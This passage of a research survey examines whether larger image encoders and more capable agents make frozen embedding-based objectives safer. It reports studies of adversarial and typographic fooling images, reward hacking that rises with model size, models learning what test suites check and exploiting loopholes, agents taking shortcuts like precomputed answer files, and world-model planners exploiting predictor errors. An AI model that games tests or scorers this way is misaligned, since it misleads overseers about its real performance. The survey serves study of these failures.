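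Moving the image and text embeddings part of the way towards each other did more. The existing fooling images had outscored at least 98% of photographs, and after the change they outscored only 1 to 3%. But new images optimized against the altered encoder still outscored between 39 and 63%, so testing only on the old images would have made the repair look almost complete.

### Small changes to real photographs

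An optimizer can also start from a real photograph and make changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers measure "adversarial robustness" by limiting how much each pixel may change, searching for the most damaging change within that limit, and counting how often the encoder still picks the right category.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, allowed each pixel to change by up to 4/255 of its range, about 1.6%. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and none of the altered ones. It also scored zero on altered images from all 14 other datasets they tested. Their own encoder, a larger ViT-H/14, classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly and 60.0% of altered ones.

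The larger encoder's size is unlikely to be the main reason for its score. Wang and colleagues trained it from the start on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training), using a dataset of about a billion images. Earlier researchers briefly retrained OpenAI's smaller encoder in a similar way, and their versions reached 35% and 43%. Even the larger encoder scored only 5% on altered satellite images.

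*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that the large ViT-H and ViT-G encoders are especially robust among adversarially trained models, but attributes this to the scale of the adversarial training and the use of CLIP's frozen text encoder. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) found that standard CLIP had limited robustness even when each pixel could change by only 1/255, and also improved robustness by retraining.

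These results don't show whether size helps an encoder that has had no adversarial training. If small and large encoders both score zero, the test can't distinguish them, even if the large one needs somewhat bigger changes before it fails. The results do suggest that a designer worried about such images should choose a frozen encoder based on how it was trained. An adversarially trained encoder can be frozen and used like any other.

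### Handwritten words

The best evidence on encoder size comes from a much simpler kind of misleading image. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They checked whether each encoder gave the photograph a higher cosine similarity with the object's name or with the word on the note.

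The researchers tested 99 encoders on the collection's 1,162 photographs. When they painted over the words, most encoders chose the object nearly every time. With the words visible, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average, and they found no noticeable correlation between an encoder's size and its accuracy.

Comparing encoders trained on the same data better isolates the effect of size. The table shows how often each encoder chose the object when the word was visible, so 50% is chance. The parameter counts are approximate and cover both the image and text encoders.

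| Training data | B/32 (0.15 billion) | B/16 (0.15 billion) | L/14 (0.43 billion) | H/14 (1 billion) | bigG/14 (2.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% | 62.5% | 63.0% | 70.9% |
| MetaCLIP | 79.9% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 62.3% | 68.0% |
| DataComp-1B | – | – | 72.6% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 39.7% | 40.1% | – | – |

Scores don't rise consistently with encoder size. bigG/14 beats H/14 by 3 to 8 points in all three series that include both, and the robot, which never knelt with H/14, always knelt with bigG/14. But in two of those series bigG/14 does worse than B/32, which has about a seventeenth of its parameters, and in the third it does worse than L/14. Even the widest gap between bigG/14 and H/14, 7.9 points on LAION-2B, is only slightly bigger than the 7.3-point gap between two versions of ViT-g-14 that were both trained on LAION-2B. Those versions scored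 69.3% and 61.9%, and the one with more training did worse.

With the words painted over, accuracy in the LAION-2B series rose from 98.5% for B/32 to 99.4% for bigG/14. The larger encoder was better on ordinary images but more easily misled by writing, as opponents of embedding-based objectives would predict.

Patch size explains part of the pattern. B/32 and B/16 have about the same number of parameters, but B/16 divides the picture into smaller patches and does worse in every series, probably because smaller patches make handwriting easier to recognize. Some B/32 encoders trained on only about 128 million samples chose the object around 90% of the time whether or not the word was visible, presumably because they had never learned to recognize writing, so in this case improving the encoder created the wrong state.

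Training data made a larger difference than encoder size. B/16 encoders from the same team ranged from 68% to 92% accuracy depending on the training dataset. SigLIP did better than most CLIP models. Its larger L/16 version beat its B/16 version by 5.5 points at the same image resolution, so size may still help within a well-chosen series.

Westerhoff and colleagues compared two captions for one image, whereas an agent's objective compares many images for one caption. An image of a clock beside the word "taxi" might match the caption "taxi" better than "clock" and still score lower for "taxi" than an image of a real taxi. The test shows that a written word raises the score for an absent object, but not always above the score of an image that contains the object.

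The LLaVA models connect a frozen CLIP encoder to a language model. All the versions tested use the same OpenAI encoder, which chose the object in only 34% of photographs when scored by cosine with a caption. Connected to a language model with 7 billion parameters, it chose the object in 58%, and with 34 billion parameters, 85%. The encoder's patch features must have held enough information to tell the object from the note, and the cosine lost it. A designer might gain more by replacing the cosine than by enlarging the encoder, although the score would then no longer be an embedding distance.

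### Image generators trained against a score

Training an image generator by reinforcement learning against a frozen score tests the score harder than training a robot does, because the generator can draw almost anything. Kevin Black and colleagues trained a diffusion model this way in 2023. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. One of their rewards came from LLaVA, which judged whether the picture matched a prompt asking for a certain number of animals. Without anyone designing the trick, the generator learned to write text in the picture, and LLaVA scored these pictures as if they showed the right number of animals.

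LLaVA's score is not a cosine similarity, so this is evidence by analogy, but other researchers have trained image generators to maximize scores computed directly from CLIP embeddings. One popular score predicts how attractive people will find a picture. Kevin Clark and colleagues (2023) found that when they optimized it too far, their generator produced nearly the same picture whatever the prompt. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so the generator can ignore the prompt without being penalized, and a more accurate encoder would not change that.

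The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists high-contrast image artefacts among the surface features that optimization exaggerates, because they are easier to produce than a better picture. None of this work compares encoders of several sizes under increasing optimization, so it shows that strong optimizers find errors in these scores, but not whether they find fewer in larger encoders.

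### Scoring with several encoders

A designer could try to avoid one encoder's errors by using several and rewarding only states that all of them score highly. Suppose an agent can reach a million wrong states and each encoder scores 1% of them highly. With one encoder, 10,000 wrong states earn a reward. With three encoders whose errors are independent, about one wrong state does. But if a tenth of each encoder's errors are shared by all of them, at least 1,000 wrong states still earn a reward, however many encoders the designer adds.

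Images made to fool one encoder can fail on another, as the old fooling images did on the altered version of CLIP, but images made for many encoders at once are less fragile. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built patterns of small pixel changes, each of which disrupts many CLIP encoders when added to almost any photograph. The patterns also worked on encoders not used to build them, and on larger models that contain a CLIP encoder. They were built against pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders, and those from larger pools transferred better. Some patterns only push an image's embedding away from its original position, but others pull it towards a chosen text, as a high-scoring wrong state would require.

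An agent scored by several encoders optimizes against all of them, much as Huang and colleagues did, so any error it exploits must be one the encoders share. Keeping one encoder out of the reward and using it only as a monitor avoids direct optimization against it, but the transfer to unseen encoders suggests it would miss some of the same errors. Language reward models are also only an analogy, but a fitting one. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining them reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models share some errors.

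Larger encoders may make this problem worse. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even when trained on different kinds of data. They found that vision models that do well on more tasks agree more about which images are similar, and that better language models agree more with vision models. Agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open how much of the remaining gap is noise.

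If large encoders converge on the regularities of the world, each should have fewer errors of its own, which supports the optimists. The remaining errors would be more widely shared, so adding a second large encoder would help less. Those regularities can also differ from what a designer wants. For example, written words in photographs usually name something nearby, so an accurate model of photographs should associate the written word "taxi" with taxis.

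### Agreement with human judgments of similarity

An embedding distance is a good objective only if states people consider close to the goal also have embeddings close to the goal's. In 2022, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by showing people three images, asking which was the odd one out, and checking whether the encoder's embeddings gave the same answer. The encoder's training data and training objective affected agreement with people much more than its size and architecture, which made essentially no difference.

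A linear transformation of the embeddings, fitted to people's choices, improved the agreement considerably. In later work, published in 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained existing encoders on a large set of simulated human judgments. The retrained encoders agreed better with people and performed better on unfamiliar images.

The odd-one-out test uses ordinary photographs and reports an average, so it cannot rule out wrong states at the extremes. It does weaken the expectation that making encoders larger is enough to make them judge similarity as people do.

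### Wrong states an agent can reach

Most of these images require control over individual pixels. A robot normally changes what its camera sees only by moving itself or other objects, so images that require pixel edits are not high-scoring wrong states it can reach. An agent that draws pictures or can alter its own camera feed does not have this limit.

Writing is different because it can exist in a room. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers with the target object's name in simulated homes where a robot had to fetch things. They could attribute any failure unambiguously to the stickers in only 59 of 1,199 episodes, and the stickers misled the robot in 67.8% of those 59. The robot sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object. Its software also stored the mistaken label in its map of the room, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view.

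The robot's original software did not use CLIP to label objects and was not vulnerable to this, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that do use it. They also placed the stickers themselves, so their experiment shows that such wrong states can exist in a room, but not that a robot would create them. An agent that operates a phone by touch, like those of Baumli and colleagues, could easily create one by typing "calculator" into a search box instead of opening the calculator. Baumli and colleagues did not report this happening, and their agents may never have tried it.

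Agents can also exploit the position of the camera. In a small student project, a simulated robot arm had to touch a target, and a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters rated its progress from a single camera. In over 80% of trials, the arm ended up in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, where it appeared to be at the target but was often in front of or behind it. It reached the target in 7% of trials, and training with two camera views raised this to 41%. The arm found this wrong state by ordinary movement, but the project is weak evidence about encoders because it covered one task with few training runs, nobody had reviewed the report, and the model gave numerical ratings instead of comparing embeddings.

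A larger encoder might use shadows or the apparent size of the arm to judge depth. But if the right and wrong states produce identical pictures, every encoder gives them the same embedding, and telling them apart requires another view.

Existing data show that size alone does not remove high-scoring wrong images. Text in an image misleads small and large encoders alike, and the large gains in robustness to pixel changes came with adversarial training. The data do not show whether size removes the high-scoring wrong states that a robot reaches by ordinary movement, such as the deep squat. Larger encoders probably remove some of these, since they are better at ordinary perceptual tasks such as telling a squat from a kneel. But nobody in this literature has listed the states a particular agent can reach and counted how many of them score as high as the goal under encoders of different sizes.

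## Whether more capable agents exploit the same objective more

A wrong image that scores as high as the goal does no harm until an agent produces it. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues describe the end point of growing capability, but not how quickly agents reach it as they improve. If better agents find high-scoring wrong states sooner, an encoder that is good enough for one robot may be too weak for a more capable one, even with the same goal. If better agents mostly just do the task better, a frozen objective could keep working for much longer.

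### A larger policy with the same turning point

The best-known evidence that capability makes little difference comes from a short experiment by Gao and colleagues. They optimized two language models, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion, against a 12-million-parameter reward model. The true scores of both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was also almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger model to over-optimize substantially faster. The larger model started with a higher true score and gained less from optimization. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model, gave similar results.

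Gao and colleagues suggest a possible explanation. Reinforcement learning of this kind can work like reweighting the answers a model already tends to give. Both models had first learned to imitate human-written answers, so extra parameters may only have made the imitation more accurate. That would raise the starting score without making the model better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, not how long it took, so a larger policy could still go wrong earlier in training by moving faster. That didn't happen in this experiment, because the 6-billion-parameter model had moved less than the smaller one after the same number of training steps. With best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence depends only on *n*, so the two models' true scores began to fall at about the same number of candidates.

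The experiment covers only two model sizes, a factor of five apart, and Gao and colleagues say a trend might appear with more. They also thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that are. The result therefore applies only to agents that reach a proxy's errors without looking for them.

### Better agents with worse results

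In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. They trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments, including a traffic system and an epidemic. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, how finely the agent could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained.

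In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows down the cars already on the highway. Suppose there are 20 cars and all drive at 25 metres per second after a merge. If the merging car stops instead, the other 19 can drive at 30, and the average speed rises to 28.5 although one car never arrives.

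Pan and colleagues also found thresholds at which a small increase in capability changed the agent's behaviour qualitatively and the true reward fell sharply. A designer who tested a series of weaker agents would have seen no warning. The kneeling robot's success rate made a similar jump in the other direction, from 0% to 100%, when the encoder grew. Because they expected such jumps to make monitoring difficult, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting misbehaving policies as anomalies and tested some simple detectors.

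In these experiments, the researchers wrote the rewards as formulas with a deliberate flaw, so some wrong behaviour was likely to earn more reward than the intended one. An encoder's errors are less regular, and a particular robot may be unable to reach them. The experiments show that making the agent larger can be enough to expose a flaw that a smaller agent misses, an effect Gao and colleagues did not see.

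*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found mixed results when it trained language-model policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against a fixed reward model that writes its verdict as text. When the reward model was trained to give only an answer, larger policies ended with higher quality ratings. When it was trained to reason first, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but began to decline at about step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter policy began to decline at about step 320. The two smallest policies were still close to their peaks when the recorded training ended.

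A second learned model supplied the quality ratings, so they may not match what people would prefer. The paper also measures optimization in training steps rather than KL divergence, so the largest policy may have peaked early only because it changed more per step. The paper claims no mechanism, but whatever the cause, an engineer who trained all four policies for 400 steps would find that the largest got worse for most of that time.

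### Changing the agent and the judge together

None of these experiments shows whether the agent's size matters more than the judge's. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, varied both. The agents were language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that solved school mathematics problems. The judges were frozen language models that read a problem and a solution and estimated whether the final answer was right, without seeing the correct answer. This is evidence by analogy, since the judges were not image encoders.

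Wang measured how much of a judge's initial ability to reject wrong answers was lost during training. The measure is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start and 1 if it accepts all of them. The table shows the four judges that Wang paired with both agents. A judge took longer to fool if the measure took more training steps to reach 0.3.

| Judge | Fooled by 0.5B agent | Fooled by 1.5B agent | Steps to 0.3, 0.5B agent | Steps to 0.3, 1.5B agent |
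|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 14 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 49 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 19 | 34 |

Tripling the agent's size changed little, and where it made a clear difference, the larger agent fooled the judge later. Going from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to a 7-billion-parameter judge of the same family made the largest difference in the table, which supports the optimists' view that a better judge makes a safer objective. But size alone did not determine the judge's quality. With the 0.5B agent, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, a wider range than many of the differences between sizes.

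The experiment also tested the popular idea that a judge's resistance to being fooled depends on how far its ability exceeds the agent's. Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance, in which the judge had 6.3 and 4.9 times as many parameters as the agent. If the gap determined resistance, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. But training fooled it 3.5 times sooner, because it was the weaker judge. The study's 12 pairings were too few to statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability.

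A larger limitation here is that every agent was weak. None of the judges was clearly less able than the agent it judged, and the one judge smaller than its agent solved about as many problems as the agent did. The agents' accuracy on new mathematics problems also rose by no more than 0.04 on average in any pairing, although the 1.5B agent did improve when Wang rewarded it for answers that were really correct. The experiment therefore measures how fast training finds a judge's existing errors. It does not test the case that most worries opponents of fixed objectives, in which the agent is much more capable than its judge.

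### Hacking that falls with size, and hacking that rises

Two studies from 2026 increased the agent's size under a fixed reward and got opposite results. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the answer's form and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and a third added a keyword check for objects in the image. A much larger model judged whether each answer had hacked the reward.

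Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write programs. The reward was the share of tests passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, and so match every right answer. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and less than 10% of a complete set.

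| Study | Reward | Agent sizes | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | form of the answer | 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B | 42.6%, 33.2%, 19.1%, 18.3% |
| | form and answer keywords | | 25.5%, 16.6%, 14.5%, 11.9% |
| | form, answer and image keywords | | 27.7%, 20.0%, 17.2%, 14.1% |
| Beigi and colleagues | incomplete tests | 1.5B, 7B, 14B | 8%, 48%, 65% |

The difference is probably due to how hard each exploit is. Refusing a question takes no skill, so even the smallest model could exploit the first reward. The larger models could also refuse, but they were better at earning the reward with legitimate answers. Writing an object that compares equal to everything requires some understanding of how programming tests work, which the 1.5B model seems to have lacked. With only three model sizes and one training budget, it is unclear whether the small model would have found the loopholes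 with more training.

The larger models in the image experiment were still not safe, despite falling hack rates. With the simplest reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32B model's answers worse than the same model's answers before reinforcement learning. Even with answer keywords, 26.4% were worse, although the average answer had improved. Yao and colleagues also found that hacks were more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, which suggests that training created new failures rather than only preserving old ones.

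Another reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else, so honest answers never earned points. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, hacking stayed at 48 to 53% with one training algorithm and at 67 to 68% with another, but fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with a third. Increasing model size reduced hacking less reliably when there was no honest way to score.

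#### Learning what the scorer checks

Beigi and colleagues also studied what the 14B model learned before it began to cheat. At each stage of training, they showed it the same set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how a wrong program might pass. The model could judge correctness at about step 27, predict whether the tests would accept a program at about step 47, and describe exploits at about step 103. It began hacking frequently at about step 164. The true score had already peaked at 0.49 near step 100, and later fell to 0.12 while the proxy rose to 0.86.

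This ability to understand the tests grew with model size. By the end of training, the 1.5B model answered all three questions well for 10% of the test programs that exploited a loophole, compared with 62% for the 7B model and 78% for the 14B model. Understanding the tests did not always lead to cheating. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 understood them best, at 82%, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of its size.

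The model could also adapt when the reward changed. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the loopholes after the model had begun cheating, it moved to the one that remained. When they replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones, its hack rate dropped from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But it retained what it had learned about the flawed tests, and when they returned, frequent hacking resumed after 22 steps instead of 164. So an agent that behaves well under a corrected score could still exploit the old one almost immediately if it returned.

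This resembles the proxy manipulation that Gao and colleagues warned about. The researchers knew about the loopholes, and the experiments involve only programming. An agent that has learned to predict an evaluator's verdicts may behave quite differently when the evaluator is an image encoder, whose errors are harder to describe in words.

### Capable models that do not cheat

Size is a crude measure of capability, and agents of similar ability can differ greatly in how often they cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 commercial and open models on tasks with files and programming tools, such as searching logs or speeding up code. Each task had an honest solution and a few shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers that the task description never mentioned. Automatic rules flagged the use of shortcuts, and manual checks agreed in 94% of flagged cases.

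Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and took no shortcuts on the standard versions, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and took shortcuts in 11.8% of its runs. Across all 13 models, success and shortcuts were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.06. Training after pretraining seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same pretraining, but V3 then learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning, and their shortcut rates were 0.6% and 13.9%. Thaman calls this an association because the two models' later training differed in more than one way.

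Models also took shortcuts more often when the honest solution was harder. Thaman made versions of the tasks that left the shortcuts unchanged but raised the typical number of steps in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The shortcut rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The small increases may be due to chance, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A low rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on hard ones.

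When Thaman protected the files used for grading and checked each step, shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the success rate barely changed. The equivalent for an encoder-based objective would be to remove text from the robot's surroundings or add a second camera, rather than enlarge the encoder.

Models in this benchmark were not trained on its score, so their behavior came from earlier training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small grid worlds built to test safety. Without training on the task, frontier models earned a high visible reward but did worse on a hidden safety objective. Directly optimizing the visible reward widened the gap.

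Thaman notes that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has also reported reward hacking by o3 and, in a preliminary evaluation, similar behaviour by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A benchmark that counts completed tasks without checking for shortcuts records an exploit as a success, so a model can appear more capable because it cheats.

### Knowledge, search and a model of the scorer

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "more capable" can mean at least three things. An agent may start with better knowledge of what a good result looks like, search more widely, or know better what the scorer will accept. The 10,000-state example, with 100 goals and one wrong state that scores higher than any of them, can show the effect of each.

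The robot in that example drew states uniformly at random and kept the one with the highest score. Suppose a second robot knows the task better and proposes a goal state 10% of the time instead of 1%, but still proposes the state the proxy overrates once in 10,000 draws. A third robot knows no more about the task than the first, but has some idea which state the proxy overrates and proposes it 10% of the time. The table shows how often each robot ends up in a goal state.

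| Robot | 10 draws | 100 draws | 460 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 9.6% | 62.8% | 94.6% | 36.8% |
| Better knowledge of the task | 65.1% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 36.8% |
| Some knowledge of the scorer | 3.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A robot that knows the task better succeeds much more often with a short search but is exactly as vulnerable to a long one. It would fail later only if it also became less likely to propose the wrong state. For example, if it proposed that state once in 100,000 draws, it would still succeed 90.5% of the time after 10,000 draws. Along each robot's row, more draws help at first and then hurt. If the robot knows the scorer's error, even a search of ten draws is dangerous.

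Gao and colleagues' policies differed mostly in how much they knew about the task, which fits the larger policy's higher starting score and unchanged turning point. Yao and colleagues' larger models, which had better honest answers available, probably also differed mostly in task knowledge. Pan and colleagues widened the search by giving agents finer actions and longer training. Larger networks could also represent behaviours that smaller ones could not. Beigi and colleagues studied knowledge of the scorer and found the sharpest increase in hacking with size.

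### Agents scored by an image encoder

Most agents in the CLIP experiments started with no knowledge of the task. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid began with random movements. So did the agents of Baumli and colleagues, who saw no over-optimization within their training budget. For such agents, more capability mainly means a wider search, through longer training, a larger network or finer control of the body. The finding that a larger language model over-optimizes no sooner than a smaller one therefore gives little reassurance about these agents, because it depended on both models having already learned to give good answers.

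Finer control can let an agent reach many more postures that the same encoder overrates. Suppose the encoder overrates one posture in a billion for a robot arm with six joints. If each joint can take 10 positions, the arm has a million postures, and probably none of them are overrated. If each can take 100 positions, it has a trillion postures, of which about a thousand are overrated. These are likely to cluster, so they might all be variants of one posture, and a smooth movement could lead to them from an ordinary posture.

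Like the language models, a robot that starts from demonstrations or a large pretrained policy would have more knowledge of the task. This should help as long as the search stays short. The goal is then to keep the robot near behaviour that people have shown it, which a KL limit or a quantilizer can also do.

It is less clear whether an agent can learn to predict an image encoder's mistakes. A policy trained from scratch receives only a score for each image and has no separate notion of an encoder, though training will still push it towards whatever the encoder overrates. An agent built on a language model could know from its training data that CLIP confuses written words with objects. If it also worked out that CLIP was scoring its screen, it might type "calculator" into a search box to raise its score, and it would need very little trial and error. Neither the CLIP experiments nor the studies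 of language models tested this.

A planner computes the embedding distance of every candidate itself, so it does not need to guess which ones will score well. Only a short search or an inaccurate world model limits how much it can exploit the objective.

None of these experiments varied both agent capability and image encoder size. Rocamonde et al. and Baumli et al. enlarged the encoder but did not test more capable agents against it, while Pan et al. enlarged the agent but used hand-written rewards. Wang's grid comes closest, but its judges were language models and its agents were weak. If its pattern carried over to images, encoder quality would matter more than agent size as long as the agent was weaker than the encoder. There is no comparable measurement for agents stronger than their encoder.

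## Agents that plan by embedding distance in a world model

An engineer can lengthen a planner's search without retraining anything, so the pressure on a frozen encoder can rise overnight.

These agents follow the design of DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, which both pair a frozen encoder with a trained predictor. The recordings used to train the predictor need no rewards because the goal comes later as an image. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) notes that such a model can therefore be used for new tasks without retraining.

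### One decision, step by step

The predictor is a neural network that takes the embeddings of the last few images, together with the robot's actions, and outputs the next embedding. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM's predictor to minimize

$$\left\| p(z_{t-H:t},\, a_{t-H:t}) - z_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the frozen encoder's embedding of the image at time *t*, $a_t$ is the action, and *H* is the number of earlier steps the predictor looks back on. Training can improve only the predictor's guesses, because the embeddings stay fixed. An encoder that learned at the same time could bring this error to zero by giving every image the same embedding, which researchers call collapse.

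The agent chooses its actions with the cross-entropy method. In LeWorldModel, a small system that Singh tested in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), each round of the search tries 300 action sequences. The predictor estimates the embedding after each action in a sequence, using each prediction as input for the next, and the planner keeps the 30 sequences that end closest to the goal's embedding. The next round tries sequences similar to those 30. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 sequences, the robot carries out the start of the best one, takes a new picture and searches again. Picking the best of 9,000 random draws would correspond to a KL divergence of about 8.1 nats, and the real figure is probably higher because each round searches near the best sequences from the previous one.

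DINO-WM, which uses a similar loop, reached its goal in 98% of trials in a simulated maze, 96% in a room divided by a wall and 92% with a robot arm. It also succeeded in 90% of trials at Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. When the block shapes were not in the predictor's training data, it succeeded in only 34% of pushing trials.

*V-JEPA 2* applied the method to real robots. Its encoder learned from over a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), and the planner controlled Franka robot arms without any training on the tasks. For tasks that involved grasping objects, the planner relied on given subgoals, so it did not have to plan the whole task by itself.

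Among later systems, V-JEPA 2.1 is a pretrained encoder of the same family, while LeWorldModel trains an encoder of only 5.5 million parameters from scratch, together with its predictor, and adds a loss term that spreads the embeddings out so that they do not collapse. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeWorldModel solved 98% of Push-T trials. H-JEPA stacks two to four world models that work at different time scales. The top one plans a few long strides, and the state it predicts after the first stride becomes the goal of the model below. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72% success rate for H-JEPA on 50 tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze.

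### How a plan can win without reaching the goal

The planner scores the predictor's estimate of the encoder's output for a future state, not the state itself, so a plan can score best because of an error in either network. Suppose the goal image shows the humanoid robot kneeling, and the planner compares three plans, with distances invented for illustration.

| Plan | Predicted distance to the goal | Distance after acting | Where the robot ends up |
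|---|---|---|---|
| Kneel | 2 | 2 | kneeling |
| Lunge forward | 1 | 9 | on its face |
| Deep squat | 1 | 1 | squatting |

Kneeling doesn't reach a distance of 0 because the light and the exact pose differ from those in the goal picture. The lunge gets a lower distance than kneeling because the predictor's output wrongly shows the robot landing on its knees. The squat is predicted correctly, but it also gets a lower distance because the encoder wrongly places it closer to the goal picture than it places a real kneel.

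Taking a new picture after each action helps with only one of these errors. After the lunge, the camera shows a robot on the floor, the distance jumps to 9, and the planner tries something else, though the fall may already have broken the robot's arm. After the squat, the distance computed from the new picture is still 1, so the planner has no reason to move. Only the squat is a wrong state that the frozen encoder scores highly, and a larger encoder might fix this by pushing its distance above 2. The lunge error comes from the predictor, which a larger encoder won't necessarily improve.

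A planner can also fail without either error. If the goal is far away, every plan within reach may end at about the same distance from it, so the planner can't use distance to choose between them.

### Plans that exploit the predictor

Several 2026 studies found planners exploiting prediction errors. Liu and colleagues tested H-JEPA's planner, which starts from many random action sequences and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance. At 720 points in the maze, they stopped the search after 0, 10, 30 and 90 adjustments, ran each resulting plan from the same simulator state, and compared the predicted distance to the current subgoal with the robot's actual distance from it.

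The real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 adjustments, then levelled off, at 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7. This resembles the start of the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, although the real distance barely rose.

Liu and colleagues explain the divergence with a short derivation. Write the predicted distance of a plan *a* as the real distance minus an error, $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$. The search moves the plan in the direction

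$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

At first, optimizing a plan mostly improves the real outcome. Once little real improvement is left nearby, further optimization mostly makes the predictor overestimate how good the plan is. A planner that only chooses among a fixed set of plans is less exposed to this, because an error common to all of them does not change their ranking.

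The test gave the same frozen predictor eight plans to rank in each of 300 states. The plans came from the gradient search, from recordings of the robot in similar states, or from a network trained on those recordings to propose actions for a given goal. Random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real outcome | Picked the best plan | Real distance of the picked plan | Average gap, real minus predicted |
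|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The predictor ranked ordinary plans usefully but ranked the plans the search selected no better than chance. This may be partly because the eight selected plans had similar real outcomes, which makes them hard to rank. That similarity doesn't explain the average gap, though, which was nine times as large as for recorded plans. The search had moved to plans unlike those the predictor trained on, which Manheim and Garrabrant call an extremal Goodhart effect.

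Some of these errors were also visible in the maze. Liu and colleagues decoded the upper level's subgoals into positions and found some of them inside walls. These made up 2.34% of subgoals in failed runs and 0.89% in successful ones.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, compared predicted distance with task success on Push-T. Gradient search reached a predicted distance of 16.9, while a proposal network trained to stay near demonstrated actions reached only 73.7. Yet the search succeeded in 42% of trials and the proposal network in 48%. The search's mean squared deviation from the demonstrations was also more than three times as large. The six-point gap could be partly luck, but if predicted distance were a good guide to success, the search should have done much better than the proposal network, because its distance was more than three quarters lower.

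#### Remedies

The remedies resemble the limits on optimization proposed for other agents. In CriticJEPA, a network trained on recordings proposes plans, and the world model only chooses among them. Any further search is short, and a penalty discourages moving far from the proposal. Choosing the best of 100 proposals without further search left the robot at an average real distance of 20.2 from the goal, better than gradient search at any length. This selection corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.6 nats from the proposal network's behaviour.

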